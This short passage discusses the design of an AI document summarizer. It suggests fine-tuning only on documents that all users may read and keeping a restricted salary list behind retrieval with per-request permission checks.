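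An easier option for the summarizer's builders is to fine-tune the model only on documents that every caller may read, such as the travel policy and the staff handbook, and leave the salary list in the store. Ben can still get a summary of the list through retrieval, because the store can check his permissions each time he asks.
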